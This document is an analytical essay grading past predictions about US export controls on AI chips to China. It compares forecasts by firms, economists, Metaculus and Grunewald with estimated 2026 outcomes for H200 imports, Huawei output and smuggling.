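The early predictions are hard to grade because companies, analysts and officials mostly described an effect without saying how large it would be or when it would occur. Nvidia's prediction did have a time frame of one quarter.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Horizon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2022 | AMD | No material impact on its business | None given | Correct, as far as its accounts show |
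| 31 August 2022 | Nvidia | Up to $400 million of Chinese sales at risk | One quarter | Nvidia had a legal substitute, the A800, on sale within weeks of the October rule |
| Autumn 2022 | Brady Wang, Counterpoint Research | Chinese companies pushed to older chips, slowing their progress | None given | They bought redesigned new chips for a year, and weaker ones after that |
| Autumn 2022 | Tom's Hardware | Orders move to Nvidia's slower A30, or to rented computing power | None given | Renting became a major source, but Nvidia sold the A800 instead of relying on the A30 |
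| October 2023 | Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | New limits would "significantly slow" China's next frontier models | None given | Computing power for training became much dearer, but the lag of Chinese models did not clearly grow |
| October 2023 | Robert Atkinson, ITIF | American firms would have less to spend on research, and China more reason to make its own chips | None given | Wrong so far about Nvidia, right about China |

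Wang's prediction was reasonable given the rule, but Nvidia found a way to keep selling chips that were almost as good. The former AMD executive who said the restriction "just slows them down" was probably right, but the prediction is vague enough to fit a delay of a week or of several years. Raimondo's prediction is similarly vague, so a supporter can cite the price of computing power, which nearly tripled for Chinese buyers between the H800 and the H20, while a critic can cite test scores.

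Atkinson's worry about research budgets did not come true for Nvidia, the company with the most to lose. Its data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 117% in a year, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Customers outside China bought everything it could make. Other companies may have fared worse. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the controls, cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American companies affected by export controls since 2010 lost 8.9% of their revenue on average.

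The evidence better supports the other half of Atkinson's prediction. According to the same group, Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking equipment rose from under 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Some of that rise is due to Beijing, which in December 2025 began requiring chipmakers that want to add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The project also observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it, a question the evidence comes closer to settling.

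### What economists expected

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent American economists. Its *Chip War*, which seems to date from the second half of 2025, reports their views on three statements. Four of the 45 panel members did not answer.

| Statement, in short | Answers, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and equipment will do much to keep the US dominant in the industry for ten years | 57% uncertain; more disagreed than agreed |
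| The same controls will substantially increase China's presence in the industry within ten years | 63% agreed, 33% uncertain, 4% disagreed |
| In ten years, historians will judge that current sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs made the typical American substantially better off | 80% disagreed, including 14% strongly |

Each economist also reports how confident they are, and the Clark Center weights the answers accordingly, so an answer given with a confidence of 8 counts twice as much as one given with a 4. The 57% is a share of the panel's total confidence rather than of its members, and it includes economists who were quite confident that nobody can know the answer. The weighting would improve the result only if the more confident economists were right more often, which nobody can check until about 2035.

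An economist can consistently agree with both of the first two statements, because the US could stay dominant while China's industry grows from a small base, and the same policy could contribute to both. More economists disagreed than agreed with the first statement, so fewer than 22% agreed with it. The percentages don't show how many of them were also among the 63% who agreed with the second.

In comments published by the Clark Center, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wrote that her own research on semiconductors had changed her mind, and that past controls had slowed China down. She added that if China does come to dominate the industry, it will be despite the controls. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago expected China's presence to rise anyway, which makes it hard to credit American policy. Ivan Werning of MIT thought the controls would probably work in the short term but was much less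 sure that they would over ten years, because China would respond by investing. William Nordhaus of Yale doubted that the US could prevent leaks for more than a few years.

David Autor of MIT argued that the important restrictions are on chip-design software and ASML's lithography machines, rather than on the chips themselves. The record so far supports this. Chinese companies replaced many of Nvidia's chips with Huawei's within a few years but still have no replacement for ASML's best machines. Autor also expected the restrictions to hurt China badly at first but give it a large strategic asset later. The harm is clear by now, but the asset is still mostly a projection.

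### What the forecasting platforms asked

Forecasting sites ask questions with fixed deadlines, which makes the answers easier to grade, though the grade can depend heavily on wording. In July 2023, after press reports that the US might restrict Nvidia's A800, Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) asked users for a probability. The forecast from the 51 participants ended at 10%, and the question closed as "No".

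The US announced limits covering the A800 in mid-October, but the rule took effect on 17 November, a week after the deadline, and the question counted only the effective date. Forecasters are often graded with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible answer. Here, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible:

- With the answer "No", the crowd's final forecast scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.
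- If the rule had taken effect eight days sooner, it would have scored 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.

Although the crowd was right about the question, it was largely wrong about the policy, and its 10% forecast would have been a poor guide for someone deciding whether to stock up on A800s.

The largest set of questions is Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament of 27 questions that opened in December 2023 and runs until January 2033. It was set up to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), whose researcher Erich Grunewald wrote the questions. According to *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, the organisers also wanted to know whether major, state-sanctioned chip smuggling would appear. Major smuggling did appear, and in December 2026 even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our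 chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It is not publicly established whether the Chinese state sanctioned any of it.

In January 2024 Metaculus asked whether any Chinese company would buy AI chips in bulk from the US or one of its allies by the end of 2026. The 29 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and the answer is already known to be yes. Their forecast scored slightly worse than a constant 50% would have. That is a poor result, given that China went on to buy an estimated 1.5 million H20s, but it is only one question.

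Forecasters were much surer, at 99%, that a Chinese company would place a large order for domestic chips by then. That has clearly happened, since ByteDance alone is taking 100,000 chips from one of Huawei's smaller rivals.

A harder question, which also resolves at the end of 2026, is whether a Chinese developer will have trained a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips. The forecast once stood at 71%. It was probably near 85% in September 2025, because Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 85.00% on 2025-09-12* (2025) put the chance of exceeding that level at 44%. Both figures now look high if "frontier" means the best Chinese models, since Nvidia still leads in training those and DeepSeek plans its first large attempt on Huawei chips for 2027. Under a looser definition, a model that Zhipu built on Huawei chips might qualify.

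In March 2023, Lawrence (2023) asked in *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* whether such chips would reach China by 2024, 2026 or 2032. Metaculus annulled all three questions in March 2025. The title leaves it unclear whether smuggled chips count. If they do, the answer was yes almost from the start. If only legal exports count, the H200s that arrived in the summer of 2026 would have met the 2032 deadline more than five years early.

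Other Metaculus forecasts run to 2033. In late 2025, users gave an 85% chance that a Chinese firm will be marketing an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine by then, and a 70% chance that a Chinese contract chipmaker will have a fifth of the world market. They gave only a 5% chance that AMD, Nvidia or Google will have AI chips made in China. The 85% forecast is bold, since Epoch AI doubts that China will have such machines in 2030, but a company can start marketing a machine well before a factory can rely on it.

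### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Grunewald later made his own, much more detailed forecast of the computing power China would acquire in 2026. He expected the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei chips made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through front companies.

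If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e), his total is 800,000 H100e. He wrote that this would be enough to train six Grok 4-scale models at once. That works out to about 133,000 H100e per model, which fits the conversion reasonably well.

| Source | Forecast share | Forecast (H100e) | Best estimate by December 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 480,000 | 60,000 to 130,000 |
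| Huawei chips | 25% | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 15% | 120,000 | About 550,000, very uncertain |
| Total | 100% | 800,000 | About 1.5 million |

The figure for H200s comes from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October and less than $0.9 billion (under 1% of $89 billion) in the quarter before. The total is under $3.3 billion, or at most about 130,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping, so Grunewald's forecast for H200s was about four to eight times too high.

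His error came entirely from the Chinese government's decision to keep the chips out. Washington had approved more than enough chips by May to meet his forecast, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 or so H200s that AsiaOne describes as stored in Hong Kong, his figure would have been too low.

His forecast for Huawei was too low by a factor of more than four, if Epoch AI is right about the company's output. He had good reason to expect a shortage of HBM to hold production down, but Huawei made up much of the difference with its stockpile of foreign memory and its 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. TSMC made some of the processors in the older 910C for a front company, so part of Huawei's total might belong in the row for smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad. Both rows would still be far above the forecast.

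The smuggling estimate is based on a guess that all the suspicious server trade SemiAnalysis found in customs data was in B200s. Nobody has a good figure for 2026.

Grunewald forecast the total more accurately than its components. The total of 1.5 million H100e is about 610,000 B300-equivalents, just above the top of his range. If smuggling was half as large and the 950PR is left out, the total falls to about 350,000, close to his central forecast. But the mix was almost the reverse of what he expected, with H200s supplying perhaps 7% of the computing power instead of 60%.

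He also left out rented chips because Chinese companies don't own them, which is reasonable but greatly affects the total. He mentioned that a single cluster Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, nearly 80% of the total he expected China to acquire.

### Repeated underestimates of Huawei

Like Grunewald, other forecasters underestimated Huawei. In 2025, Huawei alone shipped more than twice as many chips as either the US Commerce Department or SemiAnalysis had predicted for all Chinese chipmakers. McGuire's median forecast for 2026 was a third below the output that now seems likely, though his high forecast was above it.

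Even Huawei's own forecast may have been too low. The company expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. For 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, well below the roughly $12,000 Huawei was charging for the 950PR in September. But Huawei earns no sales revenue from some of its chips, which it keeps for its own cloud business.

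Forecasts of which part would run short were more accurate. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would soon have enough capacity that memory would become the bottleneck instead, which is roughly what happened. It also predicted that Huawei would use up its stockpile of TSMC-made processors within nine months. It is less clear that this forecast was right, because the stockpile could have covered nearly all the 910-series chips Huawei made through the end of 2026.

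Market shares were even easier to forecast. The research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's high-end chip market in 2026, and they had passed half by July. A forecast of market share can be right even when the underlying forecasts of quantity are wrong, because a shortage of Nvidia's chips raises Huawei's share even if Huawei makes no more chips.

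### Why governments were harder to predict

Engineering forecasts start from things that change slowly. A factory takes years to build, and analysts can estimate its output from the machines bought for it. Some conclusions also hold even if the estimates behind them are far off. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The forecasts for Huawei missed mostly because the company had hidden stocks.

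Governments can change export policy very quickly. Within a year of restricting the H20, the US government had agreed to sales of the far better H200, which few people would have predicted from the 2023 rules. Measuring factories or chips would not have helped predict these decisions, because they depended on a few people and what they wanted from each other in trade talks.

Such decisions also tend to be all or nothing, so a single central estimate is a poor way to forecast them. If a forecaster in early 2026 had thought Beijing equally likely to admit 900,000 H200s or 60,000, the average would have been 480,000, the same as Grunewald's figure and badly wrong either way. An error about one import ban also affects every chip at once, whereas errors about individual factories partly cancel out.

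Each government was also reacting to the other and had reason to hide its intentions. Until someone offers better chips, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is holding out for them, as McGuire thought Beijing was, or has decided to do without them.

Governments were partly predictable. The US eventually restricted the A800, the H20 and large overseas rentals, so anyone who expected it to close a well-known gap was right. Beijing had wanted to replace American chips for years. But forecasters couldn't tell when Washington would act or how severe a shortage Beijing would accept.

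Forecasters can make a separate forecast for each possible policy decision. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the US would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no chips and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip. Neither scenario occurred. If the US received 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, the same as its share of computing power added since 2022, it gained about 11 times the 1.5 million H100 equivalents estimated for China. This calculation leaves out Google's chips, which would raise the ratio, and smaller Chinese makers, which would lower it. The ratio is closer to 11 than to 31 largely because of smuggling.
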